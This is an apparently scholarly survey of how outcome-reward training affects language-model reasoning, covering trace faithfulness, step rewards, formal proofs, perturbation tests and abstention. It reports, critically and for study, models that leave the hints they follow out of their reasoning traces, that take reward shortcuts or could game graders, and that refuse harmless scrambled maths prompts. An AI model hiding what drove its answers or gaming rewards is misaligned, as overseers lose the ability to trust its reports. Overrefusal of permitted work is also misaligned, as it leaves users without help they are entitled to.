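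Another way to test a trace is to add a hint to the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches its answer to C, the hint has influenced it, and researchers can check whether the trace mentions the hint. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic measured how often a model mentioned such influential hints as they trained it with outcome rewards on difficult mathematics and programming problems. Early in training, the share it mentioned rose by 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, relative to the starting share. It then levelled off at 28% and 20%, so most of the hints that changed an answer still went unmentioned.

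More recent work has found that reward can also make written reasoning a worse guide to how a model reached its answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, trained a 7B Qwen model on ordinary mathematics problems without hints, then tested it on questions with wrong hints. As training went on, the model became less likely to mention the hints it followed. In another experiment, they trained a 1B Gemma model on arithmetic questions that came with a professor's guess, which was right three-quarters of the time. The model increasingly followed the guess even when it was wrong, and rarely mentioned doing so.

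The arithmetic experiment gives fairly direct evidence about whether the model responds to reasons. A reliable person's opinion is some reason to believe an answer, but it doesn't make a multiplication correct. Following the guess earned the reward about 75% of the time, and overall accuracy levelled off near that figure. The model had learned a shortcut, which would be a problem even if it had mentioned the guess every time.

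*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) may help to explain why these results differ. It found that whether RLVR made traces more informative to someone monitoring the model depended on the training data, and that the improvements did not come from the models relying more on their traces. Jia and colleagues also prevented the decline without changing the reward, by letting only the words of the trace contribute directly to each update. The 7B model then kept mentioning the hints it followed, but it still followed wrong hints about as often as before.

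Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that tests of this kind are too harsh, because a trace can omit a hint simply by being a summary, which never includes everything that influenced an answer. They sampled many traces per question from a small Gemma model. The chance that at least one of 16 traces mentioned a professor's hint was close to 90%, but extra samples made little difference when hints were hidden in metadata. They also found that traces that didn't mention the hint could still carry some of its influence to the answer.

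This is a fair objection to treating every omission as deception or as proof that the trace had no effect. But a person usually reads only one trace, so a mention of the hint in another of the 16 is little help to them.

### Rewarding the steps as well as the answer

If rewarding correct answers leaves the reasoning trace unconstrained, an obvious remedy is to reward its steps too. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, tested this in chess, where a strong engine can check many claims about a position. They first trained two 8-billion-parameter models on 10,000 artificial traces. Each trace contained an analysis of three possible moves, an estimate of the chance of winning after each one, and a choice of the move with the best chance.

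They then continued the training in two ways. One version received the usual reward for the quality of its final move, a graded score based on another network's estimate of the chance of winning. The other also received rewards for accurate claims in its trace, with more weight on the kinds of claims it was still getting wrong.

| Model and training | Best move found | Average error in stated chance of winning | Choice agrees with own estimates |
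|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, supervised only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, move reward | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, move and step rewards | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, supervised only | 21.5% | 0.346 | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, move reward | 54.1% | 0.732 | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, move and step rewards | 54.5% | 0.286 | 98.5% |

With the move reward alone, both models found the best move far more often, but their written analysis got worse. The Llama model's choices contradicted its own estimates in nearly 70% of positions. This could be a failure of reactivity, in which the model recognised that one move was better and chose another. It could also be that the model chose good moves for reasons that never appeared in the trace, since its estimates had become much less accurate and may no longer have reflected what it had registered about the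 position.

Step rewards fixed the analysis but hardly changed how often the models found the best move. If the models chose their moves based on the written estimates, one might expect much better estimates to lead to better moves. They may instead have learned to play well and to describe positions accurately as two separate skills. A model could even choose its move first and then give that move the highest estimate. The measures in the table can't rule this out, because they don't show what the model would have played without its trace.

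Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a much smaller model on GSM8K. Answer rewards raised its accuracy from 44.6% to 76.0%, but the share of answers that matched the trace's conclusion fell from 82.1% to 62.1%. When they used step rewards as well, accuracy was 76.3% and the share of matching answers was 88.9%.

The chess results seem to conflict with Yu and colleagues' finding that a little supervised training before RLVR makes traces more useful. Both groups used supervised training first, but in chess the answer reward then damaged the traces. One possible explanation is that the model learned a method from o3-mini's traces that helped it reach the answer, so the reward preserved that method. The chess traces included estimates that an 8B model could not calculate reliably, so the chess model may have found better moves by relying on something else. This explanation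 would also fit Wen and colleagues' theorem that answer rewards favour correct reasoning only when it leads to the right answer more often than the alternatives do.

Yu and colleagues also tried adding a score for either causal importance or sufficiency to the ordinary reward. This generally raised both measures while accuracy stayed about the same. They worried that a model could earn the sufficiency reward by copying the question into its trace, but the improvement remained when they repeated the measurement after removing anything that restated the question.

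Other attempts have gone less well. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that giving correctness and faithfulness equal weight in the reward often left a model worse at both than before training. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that, for models that answer questions about images, training collapsed onto shortcuts when the reward required both a correct answer and a consistent trace. A reward for good reasoning also needs a verifier, and a model can learn to satisfy that verifier without reasoning well.

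Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, changed the task by rewarding models for judging whether their own answers were correct. This is still an outcome reward, but for a verdict on an answer. On a test of judging another model's solutions, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 45.6% to 62.3%, whereas rewarding it for solving problems had left it at about 46%. The models trained only to judge also solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them, and the 7B model did so with about a quarter as much text. These results suggest that a model can get better at solving problems without getting much better at recognising mistakes, so R1-Zero's increased checking, which DeepSeek had pointed to as a sign of better reasoning, may not mean that it recognised mistakes much better.

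### Two views of what traces do

Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from this evidence. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (July 2026), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, one of Puduppully's co-authors, compares traces to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. Related words may help, he says, but it hardly matters whether they form a valid argument. He thinks reasoning models mostly retrieve and combine patterns from their training data, and that the trace makes the right pattern easier to retrieve. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic, doubts that reinforcement learning encourages models to write faithful traces.

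Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, by contrast, told Quanta that the company's model reasons as a human would. He dismissed some well-known negative results from Apple as the result of a training quirk in obsolete models. The researchers Quanta interviewed agreed that findings from small, open models may not apply to the best commercial ones.

The scrambled traces support Kambhampati's comparison, since they helped the models even though they made no sense. Jia and Mu's results are harder to reconcile with it. On difficult tasks, changing one number in a trace often changed the answer, and the continuations that went wrong tended to reuse the altered material, so the content of the trace mattered in those cases. Both accounts could be right about different tasks, or even different parts of one trace.

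Outsiders can't easily run these experiments on the strongest models, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all keep their models' original traces private. According to Quanta, OpenAI released a rewritten summary of the chain of thought behind its solution of the unit distance problem, a famous question in geometry, in May 2026. Two experts produced the summary with the help of another OpenAI model. Bubeck said that the company had released the chain of thought itself.

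### Proofs in ordinary language

When a model is asked to prove a theorem, its argument is part of the answer, so a wrong argument makes the answer wrong even if the theorem is true.

Early reasoning models were much worse at writing proofs than at getting final answers right. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov and colleagues gave leading models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which ask for full proofs, and had experts grade the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the marks, and every other model earned less than 5%. Several of these models did well on competitions like the AIME, where only the final number counts. Rewarding correct answers seemed not to have taught them to write complete arguments.

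This is no longer true of the best models. The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose problems appeared after the models' training data ended. A proof earned seven points if it was complete and none if it left an essential step unproved. A different model audited each proof, and three former Olympiad medallists reviewed the audits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems. None of the other models solved the third problem in any of 18 runs.

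A model can now write proofs that meet a demanding standard, but we can't tell from the result how much answer rewards contributed, because the model's developer may also have rewarded proofs during training or trained it on good examples.

Ordinary proofs are hard to use as a source of reward partly because they are hard to grade reliably. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 20 models grade solutions that experts had already graded, and found considerable room for improvement. According to *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), frontier models can judge correctness well but cost too much to use on a large scale, and the cheaper models tested were inaccurate or favoured proofs by certain models. If developers used an unreliable grader to assign rewards, a model could earn them by writing arguments that only look convincing to the grader.

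### Proofs that a program checks

A formal proof checker avoids this problem. In Lean, the theorem and its proof must both be written in a precise language, and the program checks every step, so it doesn't matter how persuasive the argument sounds. In Wen and colleagues' theorem, β is the chance that flawed work passes, and it falls to zero if the work is the formal proof itself.

The two exceptions are a bug in the checker and a formal theorem that doesn't express what people intended. Suppose someone formalises the problem about the hall and accidentally assumes both that it has six rows and that it has seven. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so Lean would accept a valid proof that the hall contains 50 chairs, even though no real hall could satisfy those assumptions.

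The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, shows how people can deal with both risks. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read, but the theorem's statement is short enough that a reader can check it is the right one without following the proof. According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, several independent checks confirmed the proof, and the Lean community certified it the day after its release. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, describes further computer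 checks that confirmed both this proof and a 76,000-line version that had appeared on 25 November.

This is much better evidence of sound reasoning than a correct final answer, because a model might guess a number but could hardly guess thousands of connected, valid steps. The model also couldn't have relied on an existing solution, because nobody had proved the conjecture before.

Even so, a valid proof doesn't show how anyone found it. Claude might have understood the main idea and worked out the details from it, or it might have tried a huge number of possible steps and kept the ones Lean accepted. If Lean rejected the failures along the way, some of the sensitivity to reasons came from the checker. Alpöge contributed too, and in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he describes guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him towards the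 end. Any informal reasoning Claude wrote before the formal steps could also have contained mistakes, since Lean checks only the formal steps.

There is also little public information about the model's training. Quanta Magazine describes the inner workings of the leading commercial models as trade secrets. Outsiders can't tell how much of this model's training rewarded final answers, how much rewarded formal proofs, or what other methods contributed. Without a version of the model from before the reinforcement learning, they can't measure what the reward changed.

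Using Lean as a verifier in training would guarantee that every rewarded proof was valid, but it would not directly reward understanding. If the reward is 1 for a valid proof and 0 for anything else, the 17-million-line proof and the 76,000-line one get the same reward. The model could still learn habits that work only for certain kinds of theorem. A valid proof also doesn't show whether the model would notice if someone removed an assumption the proof needed.

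## Altered problems

Researchers can test whether a model notices a missing assumption by removing one from a problem and asking the question again. This kind of controlled change is called a *perturbation*. Perturbation tests require only the model's answers, so outsiders can run them on commercial models whose reasoning traces are private.

### Invariance and sensitivity

An *invariance* test changes only irrelevant details, so the answer should stay the same. A *sensitivity* test changes a detail that affects the answer. If the test adds that two chairs are missing from the hall with six rows of seven, the answer should become 40. If the test removes the number of rows, the model should respond that the question can't be answered.

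Changing the numbers exposes a model that has memorised the answer 42, but a model that multiplies whatever two numbers it sees will still pass. To catch the second model, researchers have to change a condition so that the usual method no longer works, as in the problem with the missing chairs.

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 problems. It solves 88 when we change only the names. When we instead change a condition in each problem so that the original method fails, it solves 60, and 25 of its 40 wrong answers are the correct answers to the original problems.

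The drop from 90 to 88 could easily be chance, since the standard error for a score of 90% on 100 problems is √(0.9 × 0.1/100), or three percentage points. Even an unchanged score would be weak evidence of reasoning, because a model that had memorised the answers would also score the same.

The drop from 90 to 60 is too large to be chance, but the altered problems may be harder. Added difficulty is a much weaker explanation for the 25 errors that repeat the old answer. If the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, a model making unrelated mistakes would give the old answer about once in a thousand errors, so we would expect none among 40. The new condition almost certainly did not affect the model's answer in those 25 cases. The other 15 errors might be ordinary mistakes.

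The repeated answers don't show whether the model missed the condition, treated it as a misprint, or noticed it and then went back to the old method. Measuring the effect of reward also requires running the same test on the base model. Raw counts can still mislead, because a model is unlikely to repeat an answer it couldn't find on the original problem. If the base model solves 40 of the original problems and repeats 12 of those answers, its rate is 30%. The trained model repeats 25 out of 90, or 28%, so it is no more likely to repeat an answer it could find, even though it makes about twice as many of these mistakes.

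### Names, numbers and wording

GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024), the best-known perturbation test for language models, changes the names and numbers in GSM8K's school word problems. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) reports that the models' performance differed by up to 15% between the original problems and the new ones. Adding a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer lowered performance by up to 65%.

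Kutakh repeated the test of names and numbers on 1,000 pairs of problems with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models. When the model reasoned in writing, its accuracy was 97.9% on the original problems and 96.6% on the altered ones, a drop of 1.3 points. It solved 18 problems only in their original form and five only in their altered form.

If a change were equally likely to break or fix a problem, a split this uneven would happen only about 1% of the time. But some pairs share the same original, so a few unusual originals could account for much of the difference. Either way, the effect is far smaller than the 2024 effects. This rerun did not include the irrelevant clauses, which had caused the largest drops.

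Rewording has little effect on strong models either. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested models on 130 mathematics problems and 520 reworded versions. GPT-5's accuracy was 97.7% on the original problems and 96.9% on the reworded ones, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's went from 96.1% to 96.4%. Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a Microsoft model with under four billion parameters, fell from 70.0% to 63.9%.

Models' accuracy seems less stable on puzzles they find hard. *A2RBench* (2026) replaced familiar symbols in abstract puzzles with others, such as the digit 0 with the letter a, and Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 39.3% to 34.8%. *RiddleBench* (2025) shuffled the order of the clues in puzzles about family relationships, which lowered the accuracy of Alibaba's QwQ-32B from 42.5% to 35.8%. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the same puzzles raised the model's accuracy by 2.7 points. Chance is a simpler explanation for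 this gain than the paper's suggestion that the sentence disrupted a brittle heuristic and forced the model to reason more robustly. If the gain was due to chance, some of the drops of similar size may be too.

### Scrambled text

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, made much stranger changes. They transformed the text of the AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 problems in 13 ways without altering the mathematics. One transformation reverses the order of the words, another mixes two problems together letter by letter, and another inserts "not not" before numbers and adjectives. Each problem came with an explanation of how to recover the original text, except for those with double negatives, which need no decoding.

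Accuracy fell by an average of about 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro across the 13 transformations. Models with openly available parameters did much worse. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking lost 47% and Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B lost 53%.

Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, but for a different reason. It refused most of the prompts with rearranged symbols, so the 52% figure is a poor measure of its mathematical ability. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters mistook the scrambled text for an attempt to get around its restrictions.

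Much of the other models' difficulty was in reading the text. In one transformation, the text runs left to right along the first line of a grid, right to left along the second, and so on. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the AIME 2024 problems in this form. When the text ran down the first column and up the second, the model solved 65%. The problems were identical, so the 34-point difference must come from recovering the text or from the effect of that extra work on solving the problems afterward.

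The set-up could make this effect larger. Golikov and colleagues stopped each response at 32,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and counted unfinished responses as wrong. A model that used most of its tokens on decoding might have had too few left to solve the problem.

They also gave models several ordinary, unscrambled problems in a row and graded only the last one. The open models became less accurate as the number of earlier problems grew. Decoding a scrambled question at length might lower accuracy in the same way, even when the model recovers the question correctly.

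Someone who struggles to read text arranged in columns may still be good at algebra, so a low score here isn't much evidence against reasoning. A high score is also weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks, because a model that memorised the answer to the original AIME question can still recall it after decoding the text. These tests mainly measure whether a model can recover the premises from unusual text, which it has to do before it can respond to them.

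### Conditions that defeat the old method

*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of change directly. Between them, twelve PhD students wrote two new versions of each of 279 difficult problems from the MATH dataset. The simple version has a different answer, but the original method still works. The hard version looks almost the same as the original problem but needs a different method.

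For example, one original problem has ten people sitting around a table. Three of them, chosen at random, will give a presentation, and the task is to find the probability that they sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 possible groups of three, and ten of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three speak in a particular order, and the second speaker must sit next to both the first and the third. The second speaker must therefore be in the middle seat, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer falls to 1/36.

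Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes answered 1/12. It correctly wrote that the three people must be sitting together, then ignored the order in which they spoke. It was right in half of 20 attempts, and Huang and colleagues attributed 30% of its mistakes to answering the old problem instead of the altered one.

OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, scored 94.3% on the original problems, 95.0% on the simple versions and 78.5% on the hard ones. All 18 models did worse on the hard versions than on the originals. But the hard versions require more advanced mathematics, so the drop reflects both the greater difficulty and any tendency to follow old habits.

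To separate the two, the researchers read 20 of o1-mini's errors, chosen from problems where the model failed the hard version but solved at least one of the easier ones. They attributed about 40% of these errors to memorisation. If that proportion held across all such errors, memorisation would explain roughly half the drop, though a sample of 20 can give only a rough idea.

RoR-Bench mostly avoids the problem of added difficulty, because its altered questions are about as easy as the originals. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) collected 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, many at primary-school level. In one problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours. In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet, but OpenAI's o1 still calculated a meeting time.

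Across all the text problems, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 22.7%, and o1's fell from 86.1% to 29.9%. The altered problems included 32 with no solution, which may be difficult for models for other reasons. But those make up only a fifth of the set, so they could account for at most about 20 points of R1's 64-point drop.

A model might also have assumed that the question contained a misprint. That would be fairly sensible when a textbook problem has one unexpected word, since a question about when two cars will meet is usually about cars that can meet. Yan, Xu and colleagues added a note saying that the questions were correct and that the model should follow their literal meaning. This raised o1's score on the altered problems to 41.0% and R1's to 26.3%. So o1 probably made some of its errors because it expected misprints, but this leaves most of the drop in both models' scores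 unexplained.

These results come from models of 2024 and early 2025. The models of late 2026 are much stronger, so drops of 60 points may no longer be typical. But the more reassuring results from newer models mostly come from tests that changed names, numbers or layout, so part of the apparent progress could come from comparing different kinds of change. The kind of change made a large difference for o1-mini, whose score did not fall when the numbers changed but fell by about 16 points when the method changed.

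### Noticing a condition and overriding it

A model can recognise a new condition and still return to the old solution. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, tried to measure this error separately from a failure to notice the condition. They altered 84 competition mathematics problems and wrote 80 puzzles that resemble famous ones but have easy answers. One puzzle describes a pair of permanently infertile rabbits. In the famous version, the rabbits breed and their numbers follow the Fibonacci sequence, but here the population never grows. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the Fibonacci sequence.

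GPT-4o-mini compared the first 15 paragraphs of each response with a reference solution to judge whether the model had recognized the new condition. The share of responses that passed is a rough measure of receptivity. Accuracy among those responses is a rough measure of reactivity, because it shows how often the model answered correctly after recognizing the condition.

Users can switch extended thinking on or off in Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. On the puzzles, the model recognized the condition in 96.3% of its responses with thinking on and 84.2% with it off. But of the responses in which it recognized the condition, only 38.3% were correct with thinking on, compared with 74.3% with it off. Longer thinking seems to have given the model more opportunities to dismiss the condition after recognizing it.

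This is the clearest evidence of a failure of reactivity in these tests, but it depends on the judge, GPT-4o-mini. Jang and colleagues told it to accept a response if any part resembled any step of the reference solution. A response could pass because it shared an ordinary calculation with that solution, even if it didn't use the new condition.

Some of the mathematics problems also have faulty answer keys. One asks for the real numbers x that satisfy (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, given that x is not 1. The key gives 3 and −1, but x = −1 makes the denominator zero, so a model that correctly answered 3 would be marked wrong. Another asks for the least possible value of a sum that has none, because the sum can get arbitrarily close to a certain number but never reach it.

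Less thinking helps only in some cases. Cutting Qwen3-32B's thinking short raised its accuracy on the altered AIME problems from 29.6% to 51.5%, but the same limit lowered its accuracy on the original problems from 72.8% to 28.7%. The altered problems often need less work, so a quick answer does well on them. OpenAI's o4-mini, by contrast, became somewhat more accurate on altered problems with more reasoning effort, rising from 26.5% to 38.5% on those adapted from MATH.

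### Isolating the effect of reward

Comparisons between reasoning models and ordinary ones rarely show what reward contributed. When o1 does better or worse than GPT-4o, the difference could come from model size, training data or reasoning length. Switching thinking on and off in one model holds size and data constant, but both modes use the same parameters, so the comparison measures the effect of thinking time, not reward.

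DeepSeek's R1 and its conversational model V3 are hard to compare, even though they were built on the same base model. On RoR-Bench, R1 scored 14.6 points higher than V3 on the original problems but only 3.9 points higher on the altered ones. Reward may have mostly strengthened familiar solutions, but R1 also learned from worked examples and writes much longer traces, and V3 had its own training after the base model. When the note about literal meaning was present, V3 scored one point higher than R1 on the altered problems.

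The most useful comparisons test a base model and its reward-trained versions on the same altered problems. Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025), in *VAR-MATH*, did this by replacing the numbers in problems from the AMC and AIME competitions. They wrote up to five versions of each problem and calculated the average accuracy across them:

| Model | AMC 2023, original | AMC 2023, new numbers | AIME 2024, original | AIME 2024, new numbers |
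|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | 36.9% | 22.7% | 10.8% | 7.9% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo-7B | 61.4% | 52.2% | 23.8% | 20.4% |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6% | 54.4% | 34.0% | 22.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 33.4% | 27.4% | 8.8% | 7.9% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3% | 85.7% | 51.7% | 50.9% |
| SRPO-Qwen-32B | 86.7% | 73.9% | 55.6% | 46.9% |

Most of the improvement from training carried over to the problems with new numbers. DAPO training raised the 32B model's accuracy by 58.9 points on the original AMC problems and by 58.3 points on the altered ones. This would be very unlikely if the model had mainly learned to recall the published answers. When the numbers in the AMC problems were changed, the base 7B model lost a larger share of its accuracy than any of the trained models, which fits the earlier evidence that Qwen2.5 models had memorised some benchmark questions.

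The results for AIME 2024 are less consistent. Oat-Zero gained 23.2 points over its base model on the original problems but only 14.4 on the altered ones, and SRPO's gain was also smaller on the altered problems. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so a few problems can change these figures substantially. Some of the improvement may also come from learning to present answers in the required format, which would raise scores on both versions equally.

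Yao, Cheng and Tan are much more pessimistic and conclude that some training methods rely on superficial heuristics. They prefer a strict score, which gives credit for a problem only if the model solves every version of it. On AMC 2023, the strict scores of the five trained 7B models were on average about 38.5% below their scores on the original problems.

But the strict score would fall even if new numbers made the problems no harder for the model. If a model had an independent 80% chance of solving each version, it would solve all five only 33% of the time. The strict score is a useful measure of consistency, but comparing it with accuracy on a single version exaggerates the effect of changing the numbers.

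Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, found further evidence that reward training had not mainly taught models the answers to particular questions. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which started at 68.8% on the MATH test. Its accuracy rose to 74.0% whether they trained it on the official training problems or on the test problems themselves. With supervised training on questions and answers, however, accuracy was 23.6% after training on the official training problems and 64.2% after training on the test problems.

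The researchers conclude that ordinary benchmarks no longer show how well reward-trained models generalise. But the result is fairly encouraging on memorisation, since the model had every opportunity to learn the test answers and gained nothing from it. Longer training might change this, because in Yue and colleagues' experiment, accuracy after 450 steps was much higher on the training problems than on new ones.

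The usual method can still solve a problem after its numbers and question have changed. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tested reward-trained models in counterfactual scenarios, where models with strong benchmark scores struggled. This would count against the reward only if the models had done better in these scenarios before being trained with it.

Jang and colleagues made this kind of before-and-after comparison on their altered AIME problems, using Qwen2.5's instruction-tuned models and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which was trained with a simple reward for correct answers. At 7 billion parameters, the reward-trained model was 43.0% accurate, compared with 51.5% for the instruction-tuned model. At 32 billion, the reward-trained model was slightly more accurate, at 48.9% compared with 45.8%. The margins of error overlap at both sizes.

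At both sizes, the reward-trained model registered the new conditions slightly more often but was less likely to answer correctly when it did. Among the 7B models' responses that registered the condition, 47.5% were correct with reward training and 63.0% without it. This hints that reward training could improve receptivity while weakening reactivity, but the faulty answer keys and lenient judge make it hard to be confident.

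The pairs may also differ in more than the reward. Jang and colleagues describe the 7B version of Open-Reasoner-Zero as starting from the instruction-tuned model, but the title of its developers' paper refers to reinforcement learning on the base model. If it did start from the base model, the comparison also includes the effect of instruction tuning, which teaches a model to do what users ask. A model without that training might well be worse at following an unusual condition, whatever reward it received.

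### Recovering from a false step

Researchers can also plant a false step in the model's working, as Han and colleagues did, to see whether the model recovers. In *Fragile Thoughts* (2026), inserting mathematical errors into written steps lowered accuracy by an average of 18%. Larger models generally lost less accuracy, with drops of 7% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for Qwen3-235B.

Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, tested whether reward could teach this kind of recovery. They trained two versions of Qwen3-4B using GRPO, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. One version learned from ordinary problems, and the other from a mixture in which some problems came with a flawed beginning to the solution. On those problems, the model could earn the reward only by recovering from the mistake.

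One of the flawed beginnings in their test gives the interior angle of a regular polygon with n sides as 180n/(n − 2) degrees, the correct formula with its fraction upside down. For a heptagon, this gives 252 degrees, but the interior angles of a regular polygon are always less than 180 degrees. A model that checked the result against the shape in the question would have a good reason to reject the formula.

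On 100 new problems with flawed beginnings, the untrained model solved 20, the model trained on ordinary problems solved 19, and the model trained on the mixture solved 24. Both trained models solved 41 of 100 problems without flawed beginnings. Amjith and colleagues conclude that ordinary reward training made the model more susceptible to misleading steps, but a difference of one problem in 100 is too small to support this. The standard error of each score is about four points, so even the improvement from 19 to 24 could be due to chance.

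The training also lasted only 150 steps and used only two responses per question. The model learned nothing from a question when both responses passed or both failed. A longer run with more responses per question would be a fairer test of whether ordinary outcome rewards teach a model to recover from mistakes.

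## Bluffing and unanswerable questions

If a question asks how many chairs are in a hall but leaves out the number of rows, a model that responds to reasons should withhold an answer, which researchers call *abstention*, or ask for the missing number. Abstention never earns an ordinary outcome reward, so these questions can help show whether a model follows the reasons or the reward.

The problems used in training normally have answers, so even a guess is sometimes rewarded. Training therefore makes the model less likely to abstain on those problems, and the habit of guessing may carry over to problems without answers. Adding unanswerable problems to the training set wouldn't help by itself. They have no correct answer to match, so every response would fail and the model would learn nothing from them.

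### Abstention before and after training

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems, rewarding only correct answers. All four became less likely to abstain on three sets of unanswerable questions. On one of these sets, the UMWP word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models ended at 1% or less.

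The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded "I don't know" on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct now abstained on 85% of the UMWP questions, and its accuracy on GSM8K was 85% instead of 90%. Two of the other models reached about 80% on UMWP, but the smallest reached only 4%. The larger models learned to abstain within about 150 steps, so their earlier failure to abstain was probably due more to the lack of a reward for it than to an inability to notice that something was missing.

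Song and colleagues also found that the new habit of abstaining spread to factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on unanswerable ones rose from 9% to 99%. They infer that the models had learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But all the factual questions they tested were unanswerable, so a model that refused every factual question would score 100%.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is a much broader test, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. In one example, someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Abstention dropped by an average of 24% in two reasoning models compared with the ordinary models they were built from. This result doesn't isolate the effect of outcome rewards, because both reasoning models had learned by imitating written reasoning.

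Their comparison of successive versions of Tülu 3 is more relevant. The RLVR stage lowered abstention, after the two earlier stages had mostly raised it. The exception was questions with missing context, where abstention had already fallen sharply in the first stage, when the model learned from examples. So RLVR contributed to the decline in abstention, but some of that decline came before any outcome reward.

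Imitation also greatly reduced abstention on factual questions in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025). Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 questions unanswered. A version trained on responses from DeepSeek's R1 left 102, and a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left 103. DeepSeek's V3 left 480 unanswered, and R1 left 81. However, a model that abstains less is not always just guessing more. R1 was also more accurate than V3 on the questions both attempted (34.6% compared with 27.5%), and its stated confidence was closer to its actual accuracy.

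*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent before-and-after comparison. Rewarding correct answers raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 37.1% to 64.6%, but its score on questions with missing premises fell from 22.8 to 8.7. A 14B model's score on those questions fell from 29.2 to 5.3.

They then removed or altered a premise in about 30% of the training problems and used a graded reward for those:

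- asking for the missing premise: 1
- answering with a formula, such as 7n chairs for n rows: 0.6
- abstaining: 0.3
- stating an assumption and answering: −0.3
- silently inventing a value: −1

With this reward, the 8B model scored 51.7 on missing premises and still solved 64.2% of the AIME problems. The test graded responses by the same categories as the reward, so some of the improvement may just be the model learning the preferred style of reply. Still, the model became much better or much worse at handling missing premises depending on which responses were rewarded, while its gain in mathematics was about the same either way.

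### How newer models do

In early 2025, abstention rates varied widely among reasoning models. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed a necessary number from 582 GSM8K problems. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 abstained on 16.5% of these problems and OpenAI's o1 on 55.7%. The rate for o1 was higher than that of any non-reasoning model they tested, including GPT-4o (46.9%). This comparison can't isolate the effect of reward, but it shows that a reasoning model isn't necessarily bad at abstaining.

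More recent models from the leading companies still answer many questions that have no answer. Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP* (2026), a leaderboard page, lists GPT-5.2 as abstaining on 67.9% of unanswerable word problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 on 62.3% each. None abstained on a problem that had an answer. The percentages are consistent with a sample of only 53 unanswerable problems, in which case GPT-5.2's lead would be three problems. Newer models have since replaced all three.

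In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) found lower rates, from 18.6% to 41.4%, in a mix of commercial and open models that did well on answerable problems. The lowest figure matches the one they give for a 14B model distilled from R1, so the range is a poor guide to the strongest models.

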